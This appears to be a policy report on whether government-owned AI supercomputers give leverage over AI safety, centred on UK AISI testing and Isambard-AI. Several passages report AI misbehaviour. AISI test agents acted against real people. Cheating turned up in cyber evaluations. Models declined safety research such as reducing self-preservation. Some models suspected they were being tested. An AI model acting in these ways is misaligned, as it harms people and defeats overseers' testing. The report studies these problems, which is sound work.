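# Does publicly owned compute give governments real leverage over AI safety?

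## What leverage means and how governments obtain computing power

Publicly owned compute is computing hardware that belongs to a government, a public body or a public university. In AI policy, the phrase mostly refers to supercomputers with many specialised chips, the kind developers use to train and run AI models. Governments have owned supercomputers for decades. Defence agencies paid for many of the first ones in the United States, as Davies and Vipra recount in *Computing Commons* (2025), and national laboratories later used theirs for climate models and nuclear weapons simulations. Spending on AI in particular is newer, as is the claim by some governments that this spending will help with AI safety, which means finding out whether AI models can cause serious harm and preventing it.

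Safety is a minor motive for public computing projects in most places. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covered 185 government-backed AI projects in mid-2026, 59% of them for infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers. The motives CNAS lists are national security, economic growth, culture and independence from American and Chinese suppliers. A government that does appeal to safety could instead rent the same chips, sign an agreement with a developer or pass a law, so this report needs to establish what ownership adds to those options.

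### Models, weights and GPU-hours

Training produces an AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on its training data. Running a model means using the finished weights to respond to requests. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can use tens of thousands of chips for months, while running a single copy uses far fewer.

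Whoever holds a model's weights decides who can examine it closely. Developers of closed models keep the weights, and outsiders send requests to the developer's servers. If the developer publishes the weights, making the model open-weight, anyone with enough compute (the processing power used for AI work, and the chips and data centres that supply it) can run and alter the model.

The usual unit for pricing and allocating compute is the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip working for one hour. A thousand chips running for a day come to 24,000 GPU-hours. A new chip does much more work in an hour than an old one, so analysts often measure whole machines in "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia.

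### Four ways for a state to get compute

The most direct way for a government to obtain computing power is to buy a machine. Frontier and El Capitan, two US government supercomputers, cost about $600 million each, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). A state that buys a machine chooses the hardware and decides who may use it, but it also pays for the electricity and staff and still owns the chips as they age. It also continues to depend on suppliers. Nvidia provides the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, and CNAS concludes that a country which builds data centres to escape American cloud companies only moves its dependence to another layer of American technology. Pilz and colleagues add that Washington could cut off chips to foreign projects that threatened its lead. A machine already installed is harder to take away,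 but replacing it some years later requires the same supplier's consent.

A state can also rent computing power from a cloud company. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, give speed as the main advantage, because the government avoids years of planning and construction. They object that renting leaves the government dependent on a few large firms and with a weaker grasp of the technology, which makes it a worse customer. Renters also face price risk. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) put the rise in GPU-hour prices that year at about 30%. A long fixed-price contract would protect a public agency from such a rise, but a monthly cloud budget would not.

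Cloud credits are vouchers for renting compute from a commercial provider. A government can pay for them or distribute ones that companies donate. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) describes voucher schemes in several Chinese cities that cover 40–50% of the cost for AI start-ups and researchers. The state can attach conditions to a voucher, such as a duty to publish the results, but it has no control over the machine. Davies and Vipra also warn that vouchers may simply subsidise the dominant cloud companies.

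The last way is to host a machine that a company partly pays for. A public laboratory might provide the site, power connection and scientific staff, while companies provide chips or money. Argonne, a US government laboratory near Chicago, is working with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle on Solstice, a system with 100,000 Nvidia chips (*Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*). The contract determines what the state gets, including how many hours go to public users, who decides which jobs run first, and whether the company can run its own work on the machine. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that most existing public schemes mix public and private provision in some similar way, and saw a risk that governments would give up control by doing so.

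Writers on this subject often use "public compute" for all four. Davies and Vipra define it as any use of government funds to give particular groups access to compute, including through vouchers. Their classification of the types of public compute is one of the few that mention safety. They list AI safety research as a good use for AI-focused machines that the state provides directly, but not for vouchers. This is informed opinion based on desk research, two roundtables and interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts, rather than a comparison of results.

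### Capacity, bargaining power and control

Leverage here means being able to learn, prevent or change something about AI development that the state otherwise could not. It is more useful to separate the kinds of leverage than to speak of them as one thing, as governments tend to do, because a supercomputer can provide a lot of one kind and none of another.

Capacity means that the state can run a test itself. A government institute with chips and skilled staff can, without asking permission, download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and measure how much it would help someone plan a cyberattack. This often takes a modest amount of compute. Interviewees told the Ada Lovelace Institute that most researchers and start-ups need small clusters of chips for development work, along with software and support, far more than they need an enormous machine.

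A state has bargaining power when a developer changes its conduct because of something the state has. The developer might hand over a model before release, or delay a launch until it has fixed a flaw. Public compute could have this effect only if developers wanted it, and the largest ones have little reason to. In March 2025 the biggest known public AI supercomputer was El Capitan, which had 22% of the performance of Colossus, a Memphis data centre belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI. El Capitan had roughly 44,000 H100-equivalents, while OpenAI could use about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. All of El Capitan would have increased OpenAI's supply by less than 3%. For a university group or a small company, a small share of the same machine could decide whether a project happens, so a state can attach safety conditions to its GPU-hours and expect these users to accept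 them, though they seldom build frontier models.

Control means that the state can stop or redirect the use of compute. Any owner can do this with its own machine by turning a user away, halting a job, or clearing the queue in an emergency. A state needs some legal power to control machines it does not own, and a separate body of theory, compute governance, covers how rules about chips and data centres could provide that power.

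### Two questions to put to every case

Governments usually acquire their own computing power alongside other things, such as a new institute, a budget, or a deal with developers, so it is easy to credit the hardware with what the deal achieved. Two thought experiments help separate the effect of ownership from the effects of the rest.

A government that rented the same GPU-hours instead of owning the hardware might lose nothing on a single test, because the same chips give the same result whoever owns them. But it could plausibly lose continuity, secrecy and independence. A cloud company may favour bigger customers when chips are scarce, sensitive weights or test results would sit in the company's building, and the company may have an interest in the outcome. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, reports that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave,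 and that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rents mainly from Amazon and Google. A government that tested either company's models on a rented cloud could easily be renting from a firm that earns money from the developer under test or, in Google's case, from one that competes with it. However, a contract can reserve capacity, fix a price and require secure facilities, so the case for ownership depends on benefits that no reasonable contract would secure.

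A state that owned the machine but had no access agreement and no legal power could still support safety research and choose who used the machine. It could also test every open-weight model. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, these models lag less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so the tests would show roughly what frontier models had been able to do some months earlier. That would help the state prepare defences, but it would come too late to affect the release of the closed models. The state could send requests to closed models like any paying customer, but this takes only an account and a fairly ordinary server, and a supercomputer cannot load weights that its owner does not have. The remaining option would be to train a rival frontier model, at a price few governments would consider. Pilz and colleagues estimated the hardware cost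 of Colossus alone at $7 billion.

### How much AI hardware public bodies own

In 2019 the world's leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Pilz and colleagues found that public bodies owned about 60% of the total performance in their data that year, but about 15% by 2025. Over the same period, companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80%. Machines with mixed ownership made up the rest.

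Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset, calculates that the combined computing power of public machines grew 1.8-fold a year, while private capacity grew 2.7-fold. Pilz and colleagues attribute the gap to commercial demand. Once AI products attracted customers, companies each built dozens of large systems to serve users as well as to train models, while governments kept building a few at a time for research.

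To assemble these figures, the researchers searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" in successive 12-day windows from 2019 on, used an OpenAI model to extract names and chip counts, and checked each candidate by hand. They also drew on company announcements and the Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers. A system qualified if it had AI chips on a single campus and, when it opened, reached at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at the time. For the ownership shares, they classified each of 470 systems as public if a government body or university owned it, private if a company did, and mixed if both sectors owned it or if a government provided more than a quarter of a private project's funding.

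This method covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) puts coverage at 43% for Meta, 20% for Microsoft, 10% for Amazon's cloud business, zero for Apple, and under 4% for the chips Google designs for itself. Governments publish much more about their machines than companies do, so the missing capacity is mostly private and the true public share is probably well below 15%, though how far below is hard to say. In the extreme case where the data included every public machine but only 15% of all capacity, the public share would be about 2%. The direction of the change looks reliable, but the 2025 level is best read as an upper estimate.

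A newer figure of the same kind does not seem to exist, and Epoch AI's page on the public and private shares still ends in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) presents estimates based on chip sales instead of known machines. This avoids much of the coverage problem, but the estimates have no category for governments. They do give a rough upper limit on the public share outside China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and Chinese customers owned a little over 5%. The remaining 24% or so includes the compute of public bodies outside China, but also that of xAI, CoreWeave, dozens of smaller cloud companies and every other business that buys its own chips. "Sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for investments that non-US governments back, made up around 15%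 of its AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI notes that companies appear to own most of that hardware, so these sales may not signal a revival of public ownership.

Counts of machines make public computing power look greater. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 44 state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from 3 in 2018, as well as 41 in North America and 85 in China. These totals include machines that states own jointly with companies, and a small university cluster counts as much as El Capitan.

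These figures measure ownership, and their implications for leverage depend on the kind of leverage a government wants. A public institute that wants to run an open-weight model needs enough chips to do so, regardless of how many Amazon has bought. The decline in the public share matters more where a state hopes to steer developers by granting or refusing them time on its machines, because developers can now turn to dozens of private owners instead. Pilz and colleagues also point to a loss of visibility. When the leading machines were in public laboratories, officials could see what researchers did with them, but governments now often lack data on the extent of the AI infrastructure in their own countries. They suggest requiring companies to report it, which a state could do without owning any chips.

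Even frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they depend on. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of the first Colossus data centre and part of the second.

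## The UK AI Security Institute and the computers its tests run on

The British government tests AI models through the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside its science and technology department that was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Leading developers let it test models before release, and the government gives it priority on Britain's public AI supercomputers. For closed models, this early access does not seem to depend on the supercomputers, and the tests do not seem to run on them.

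### A test of a closed model, step by step

Suppose AISI wants to know whether a new closed model could carry out a cyberattack. Its staff write a task, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and decide what counts as success. They then run Inspect, AISI's testing program, which it made open source in 2024, on an ordinary server. Inspect sends the task over the internet to the developer's servers, with a list of the tools the model may use, such as a command line.

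The model runs on the developer's chips, and the developer's servers send back the text it produces. If the text contains a command, Inspect executes it in a sandbox, a virtual computer or network that AISI keeps apart from its other systems. The output goes back to the model, which responds with another command. This repeats until the model finishes the task or uses up its allowance of tokens, the small units of text it produces, each a short word or part of a longer one.

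A sandbox runs ordinary software, so it needs ordinary processors. "The Last Ones", one of AISI's simulated networks, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. An institute that runs its own test environment may still fail to contain the agents it tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents under test at AISI used the internet access it had given them to act against real people and organisations.

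The last step is scoring. Some tasks have an answer that software can check, such as a protected piece of data the model had to find. Others call for judgement, and evaluators often have a second AI model grade the transcript before people read it. Human review takes skill and time, but it catches both underestimates and overestimates of a model's ability. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviews 6,390 transcripts and reports refusals and faulty tools, either of which can make a model look less capable than it is. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating, which can make a model look more capable than it is, in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

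| Step | Closed model | Open-weight model that the evaluator hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Send tasks and pass messages | Evaluator's ordinary server | Evaluator's ordinary server |
| Run the model | Developer's AI chips | AI chips that the evaluator owns or rents |
| Run the tools and simulated networks | Evaluator's ordinary servers | Evaluator's ordinary servers |
| Grade the transcripts | Software, staff, and often a second model on a company's servers | The same, or a second model that the evaluator hosts |
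| Alter or inspect the weights | Impossible without the developer's help | AI chips that the evaluator owns or rents |

In a closed-model test, the evaluator could use its own chips only to host the second model that does the grading. That would make the grading more independent, but the grading model is a small part of the work. The method also limits secrecy because every task passes through the developer's servers. However well the government guards its own machines, the developer could in principle record the questions and recognise them in a later test.

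### The sabotage study and its access conditions

AISI's most detailed public account of such a test is *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026). They tested whether an AI model working as a research assistant inside a frontier AI company would sabotage AI safety research. They used four models: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5.

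The researchers built on Petri, an open-source tool that uses one AI model to test another. Sonnet 4.5 acted as the evaluator. It played the human user and made up the tools' output, so when a model under test tried to open a file, it received one that Sonnet 4.5 had just written. In the original version of Petri, this made-up output often looked fake. To make it more realistic, the AISI team intercepted the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sends to Anthropic's servers, worked out what tools it had, and imitated it.

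The scenarios varied in the purpose of the research, the activity (for example, generating training data), whether the research would change the tested model or a different one, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. A grading model flagged a small number of possible sabotage attempts. People reviewed a subset of these and judged every case they reviewed to be a false alarm. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot often openly declined to help with safety research, for instance when the aim was to reduce self-preservation in AI models.

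Anthropic had given AISI the full reasoning text of its models, the working notes a model writes before it answers or acts, but OpenAI had not done so for GPT-5. In any such test, a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, and without the reasoning text this suspicion is harder to detect. When the models could reason first, the Opus 4.5 snapshot mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but its reasoning was hidden and it wrote little other text while using tools, so this is weak evidence that it did not suspect a test. More British chips would not have helped, since only OpenAI could have supplied the missing text.

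The same dependence caused a smaller problem. For one comparison, Souly and colleagues had to use the released version of Opus 4.5 instead of the snapshot, because of what they call availability issues. They expected the two versions to behave alike, and both versions did on other measures. Still, a tester who reaches a model through someone else's servers can lose access to it between experiments.

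The paper does not mention a public supercomputer, and the method did not require one, because all four models and the evaluator were closed. AI Tech Connect, a trade site, reports that AISI ran the study on Isambard-AI, a publicly owned supercomputer in Bristol, and that the results are credible because the study did not depend on the developers' machines. To run the models there, AISI would have needed Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over the weights of some of their most valuable products, and nothing in the paper suggests that they did. The program that sent requests to the models could have run on Isambard-AI or almost any other computer. The site also misidentifies the evaluator model as Sonnet 4.6.

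AISI had early access to developers' models before Isambard-AI went live. It published pre-deployment evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, both with its American counterpart, and AI Tech Connect reports that Isambard-AI went live in June 2025. This order counts against the claim, in the same AI Tech Connect article, that the pre-release snapshot shows AISI can now demand early access because it has its own supercomputer. The promise of large public machines may still have helped persuade developers to take the institute seriously.

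### Voluntary access and what it has changed

AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so "demand" is also the wrong word. AISI has since extended a partnership with Google DeepMind and begun one with Microsoft. The arrangements go beyond early access. Developers normally run filters alongside their models to block dangerous requests. As a trusted tester, AISI can turn off the filters for cyber misuse to measure what the model can do without them. A member of the public with the same computer and a paid account would test the model and its filters together.

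This access has produced real leverage. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, reports that AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models, and that before the release of GPT-5 it found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons. OpenAI fixed all of them before the launch. It had its own reasons to fix such flaws and might have found some of them anyway, so "coercion" would be too strong a word. But early access, and staff who knew how to attack a model's safeguards, let the state learn something it could not have learned from outside and led a developer to change its product before the public had it.

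The arrangement is weak because a developer can end it, delay it or leave something out, as with GPT-5's reasoning. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including AISI's. It uses a definition of accountability that requires an overseer to be able to see what the other party does, make it justify itself before a competent body, and impose consequences. Voluntary agreements give AISI much of the first ability but no power to compel the rest. The European Union has tried to close this gap with a legal power to demand access to models, which owning computers cannot provide.

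### Work that does need chips

AISI's own engineers have set out where large machines come in. In June 2026 AISI released its *Engineering Playbook*, a guide for other organisations that want to test AI models, which divides the infrastructure into five layers:

- **Evaluate** is the software that sets the tasks and scores them.
- **Isolate** covers the sandboxes, with stronger containment for riskier work.
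- **Connect** sits between the researchers and the companies whose models they call. It keeps records and controls spending.
- **Run** is the researcher's workspace, with a computer, data, some compute and a way to turn the work into a usable application.
- **Scale** provides supercomputer-scale capacity for hosting and studying the largest open-weight models.

A closed-model test uses the first three layers and an ordinary workspace. A public supercomputer has an obvious use in the scale layer, whose stated purpose is work with open-weight models.

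The simplest use of published weights is to run them. A model on the institute's own machine sends no data back to its developer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) points out that no provider can change or withdraw such a model. An evaluator can therefore repeat an experiment months later on exactly the same model, which the sabotage team could not be sure of doing with its snapshot.

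An evaluator with the weights can also fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of examples) to test whether its safeguards would withstand an attacker who has the weights too. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often reverse this easily. In October 2026, AISI published a study of leaving dangerous data out of biological models' training, a safeguard that looks sturdier. This worked well on open-weight protein models, though fine-tuning could sometimes undo it.

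Researchers also inspect the calculations inside a model. As the model runs, each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next, and researchers try to work out from these numbers what the model is representing, for instance whether it is treating a situation as a test. Developers do not normally give outsiders these numbers for closed models. For reasons like this, some of the research by AISI's Model Transparency team needs access to a model's weights.

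None of this requires a whole supercomputer. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights were released in July 2026, is among the largest open-weight models, with 2.8 trillion weights (Park, 2026, *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*). At two bytes per weight, a common format, it takes up 5.6 terabytes. Each four-chip node of Isambard-AI has about 864 gigabytes of memory, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. Seven nodes could therefore hold the model, using 28 of the machine's 5,448 chips. In practice it would need more, because some of that memory is slow and the model needs working space, but three times as many chips would still be under 2% of the machine. To fine-tune every weight, standard methods store several extra numbers per weight and need around eight times the memory, or about 50 nodes. Other methods need less because they adjust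 only a small set of added weights.

These sums show that an institute needs chips for such work, but it could rent them. The UK's Department for Business and Trade already does this for office tasks. Its paper *Using self-hosted large language models (LLMs) securely in government* (2025) describes running language models in the department's own Amazon cloud account, in a first trial with 15 users. The department controls the model and the data without owning the chips, though it names cost as one of the biggest challenges. A public cluster can do the same job for scientists. *FIRST* (2025) describes software for sharing language models on research machines, and reports that a 24-node cluster served 76 users over ten months.

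AISI does not say which computers ran the open models in its July 2026 comparison of open and closed models, only that it did not use the developers' own paid services. It could have used Isambard-AI, another public machine or a commercial cloud, so the study is not evidence that publicly owned compute gives governments leverage over AI safety.

### A gap of four to seven months

How useful testing open-weight models is depends partly on how far they trail closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report* put the lag at less than a year overall. AISI measured the lag in cyber skills alone and found it was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

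The shorter figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a website. Every model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, a simulated network where a model has to combine many skills, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI treats this second comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks.

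The estimate could easily change. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded, and none of the open models in the study had matched them. Kimi K3 gave a first indication of whether an open model could. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it significantly below the newest frontier models. But it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. AISI had described GPT-5.5 that spring as only the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations, so open models were perhaps not far behind on this measure either.

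The two institutes published their assessment a few days before Moonshot, the Chinese developer, released the weights. They presumably accessed the model through someone else's servers, so even this test of an open-weight model did not depend on publicly owned chips.

The delay between closed models and open models with similar skills gives defenders time to prepare. If a closed model can break into a certain kind of network today, hospitals and banks have perhaps half a year to repair theirs before criminals can download a model with similar skills and no working safeguards. AISI first learns about the danger from the closed model, through its access agreements. It can later host the open model to find out whether the danger has spread to a model anyone can download. Once the weights are public, neither the developer nor a government with a supercomputer can monitor users, ban them or withdraw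 the model.

### Why longer tests cost more, and who pays

Early tests of language models were mostly questions with short answers, and cost little to run. Agents cost more to test because they work through many steps and reread much of their earlier work. They have also become good enough to make long tests worth running. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time in 2025, up from less than 5% in late 2023.

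The number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time the task would take a skilled person. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. An evaluator who stops the agent too early will therefore fail it on the hardest tasks. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

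The number of tokens a model can use per task has a large effect on results. AISI estimates how long a cyber task, measured in human working time, a model can complete with 80% reliability. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. A government that tested with the smaller budget would have thought the danger several times smaller than it was. The newest models gain most from extra tokens, so a fixed budget also makes progress look slower than it is. But on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

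A single run is still cheap. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an AISI paper, gives an average cost of around $10 at the 50-million-token limit and a maximum below $60. But an evaluator needs many tasks and several attempts at each. Seventy tasks with five attempts each would cost $3,500 per model at the average price. Longer runs add to the expense, because success rises by about the same amount with every doubling of the budget, so each further gain costs twice as much as the last. AISI also reports a cost of roughly $85 for a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that rate, a billion-token run would cost $850, and 350 of them about $300,000. An institute with £66 million a year can afford this for important models, though probably not for every new version of every model. AISI has released a tool that stops a test once the result is precise enough, and is looking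 for ways to predict the outcome of long runs from short ones.

A closed model runs on the developer's chips, so the evaluator pays by the token for the extra computation. The developer may waive the fee for a trusted tester, but then the thoroughness of a government's test depends on how much free use the company being tested allows. Owning a supercomputer does not solve either problem, because the tokens have to come from the developer. Money helps, and so would an agreement or law requiring developers to provide enough free tokens.

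With an open-weight model, the evaluator pays for chips instead. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so renting is affordable at this scale. A public machine could make such runs free to the institute, though other users would lose that computing time. Long agent runs can quickly use up a small cluster's capacity. The 24-node research cluster described in *FIRST* generated a little over 10 billion tokens in ten months, about as many as 100 of AISI's longest runs on The Last Ones. The comparison is rough because AISI's totals seem to include tokens the agent reads as well as those it writes, and the cluster was also doing other work. Guaranteed time on a large machine would be a real advantage for an institute that wants to run hundreds of week-long tasks on open models.

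### Evidence that no outside test can produce

Some of the most important questions about a frontier developer are about what happens inside the company, such as how its staff use unreleased models and whether anyone would notice if one misbehaved. Outsiders can answer these questions only with documents, data and interviews.

In August 2026 Anthropic completed a *Risk Report* (2026), which argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and published a redacted version. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They ran no tests, so they needed no AI chips.

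Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They attributed this mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and had much less confidence in the company's safeguards. Examples withheld from the public version of the report led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have thought better of the monitoring. So would a government that had tested the same models from outside on its own supercomputer, because it could not have seen the monitoring inside the company.

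Anthropic has since gone further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to that of its employees. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people were working in Anthropic's offices on computers that Anthropic supplied. This arrangement makes sense only if an evaluation can be credible without the evaluator owning the machines. It risks making METR dependent on Anthropic, but it gives METR a much better view of matters like internal monitoring than an outside laboratory would.

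The first results came out in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR examined the danger of AI speeding up AI research, using a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

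In exchange for this access, Anthropic kept control over publication. It could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. From the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. A government institute with similar access could at least show the evidence to ministers and security officials in confidence, if the agreement or the law allowed it.

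## Isambard-AI: who a publicly owned AI supercomputer has served

Isambard-AI, in Bristol, is Britain's fastest supercomputer, and AISI has priority on it. It cost the state £225 million, and the University of Bristol runs it through its Bristol Centre for Supercomputing. Since it fully opened in summer 2025, academic researchers have had about three quarters of its time and companies about a quarter. There is no published figure for how much AISI has used.

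### Origins and a late start

The plan for a public AI supercomputer is older than AISI. In spring 2023 the review *The Future of Compute* found that Britain's lack of supercomputers suited to AI was holding back AI research and the sciences that use AI. The government responded with a £900 million fund. *Isambard-AI*, by McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, describes what followed from the point of view of the team that built the machine. In July 2023 the government asked supercomputing centres whether any of them could host a large AI system within twelve months. Bristol had a car park with enough space and 5 megawatts of power. It proposed 3,000 chips, the government asked for as many as the power supply would allow, and the final design had 5,448, all made by Nvidia.

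The government announced the project on 13 September 2023, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise won the contract to build it in mid-October, both before Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues say safety research was among the programme's priorities because the summit was approaching.

The UK government publicly linked Isambard-AI to safety at the summit. Its *Technology Secretary announces investment boost* set out £225 million for the machine and an increase in the budget of AIRR, the programme of public AI supercomputers, from £100 million to £300 million. The money also covered Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge. The Frontier AI Taskforce, then the government's model-testing team, was to have priority access to both machines. A day later the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and the government's *Prime Minister launches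 new AI Safety Institute* promised the institute the same priority.

Ministers said the machines would be running from summer 2024. The grant agreement, Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Schedule 4*, set slightly later dates, with the full system due by the end of September 2024 and research starting in December. Both dates slipped. Narayan (2026) confirms in *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, that Isambard-AI was still under construction in July 2024, when Dawn could offer early users only about 400 chips. In late 2024, pilot users got access to a first section of Isambard-AI with 168 chips, 3% of the total. Regular users began using the full machine in August 2025, according to the University of Bristol.

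AISI waited 21 months for the machine. That was still fast for a supercomputer, which the university says normally takes three to five years from funding to use, but it was slow for a safety institute. In that time AISI published tests of several closed models without the machine. Any work in 2024 that needed thousands of chips would have had to run on rented ones.

### A promise without published terms

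"Priority access" could mean a reserved share of the machine's hours or a right to go ahead of other users. In their slides *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity*, Williams and Alam (2024), two of the machine's operators, list the AI Safety Institute (AISI) next to the university's own share and the public allocation schemes, which suggests a share of some kind. But they also state that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which funds much of British research, manages time on the machine and has discretion over who comes first. So it seems that other officials grant AISI its priority and could withdraw it.

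In 2024 PoliticsHome reported an understanding that AISI would have a bigger role, helping to approve projects and having the chance to examine code running on the machine, though nobody had settled the details. This would have given AISI some control over other AI developers, at least those who wanted free public compute. The published procedures don't mention such a role. Panels of scientists or fellow applicants score the proposals, and UKRI and the science department make the final decision.

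The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's current user guide, *Applying for Access*, lists three ways to get access to Isambard-AI: public calls, the government's Sovereign AI Fund, and a small allocation for university staff. It lists no route for AISI, but this is only weak evidence that the promise has lapsed, because an institute inside the government has little need for a public application form.

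One published rule could give the promise some force. UKRI and the department reserve the right to pause any user's access for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". If criminals began using a new open-weight model to attack hospitals, and AISI needed a thousand chips that week to study it, the state could take the chips from other projects without bargaining with a cloud company. A government could write a similar right into a rental contract, but it would have to pay to keep chips in reserve or find a provider willing to interrupt its other customers. There seems to be no public account of the government using the clause.

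### What the access calls asked for

If all its chips ran all year, Isambard-AI would supply 47.7 million GPU-hours. The government has allocated this time through a series of calls. The first, the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), was open for one week. The next large one was UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, usually called AI for Science. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) followed in summer 2026. Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes smaller routes that take applications all year.

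| Route | Open to | Priority fields | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch call, June–July 2025 | Universities and public research bodies | Fundamental AI research (especially embodied AI, such as robots), biosciences, materials discovery, defence and national security | No total published in the call |
| AI for Science, November–December 2025 | Universities, other research bodies, charities and companies | Materials, nuclear fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technologies, AI-driven scientific discovery | 8 million across Isambard-AI and Dawn; 200,000 to 1 million per project |
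| AI open access, closed July 2026 | Academia, industry and the public sector | The same six as AI for Science | Up to 8 million on Isambard-AI; 50,000 to 1.4 million per project |
| Sovereign AI Fund, from April 2026 | Start-ups the fund selects | The fund's own choice | Up to 1 million per company |
| Gateway, all year | Researchers in any sector | None listed | Up to 10,000 per project |
| Rapid Access, all year | Small and medium-sized companies | None listed | Up to 20,000 per project |

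The open access call offered about a sixth of a year's capacity. Like the two calls before it, it did not name AI safety as a priority field. In June 2025 a safety researcher could have applied under fundamental AI research or national security, but the six fields of the later calls come from the government's strategy for AI in science and leave much less room for safety work. Researchers can still use the Gateway route, which offers 10,000 GPU-hours. That would run Kimi K3, the large open-weight model that needs at least 28 of the machine's chips, for about 15 days. A university group could do a useful pilot study in that time, but 10,000 GPU-hours would cover only a small part of training a large language model from scratch.

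Applicants for the larger grants have to show that their project fits a priority field, that it is ambitious or would be impossible without the machine, and that they lack computing power rather than expertise. They also answer a question about ethical and responsible research, which is the criterion closest to a safety condition. Reviewers sort the proposals into three tiers. In the open access call, applicants reviewed each other's proposals, and each had to score up to five. The organisers then allocated the hours from the top tier down, partly by lottery.

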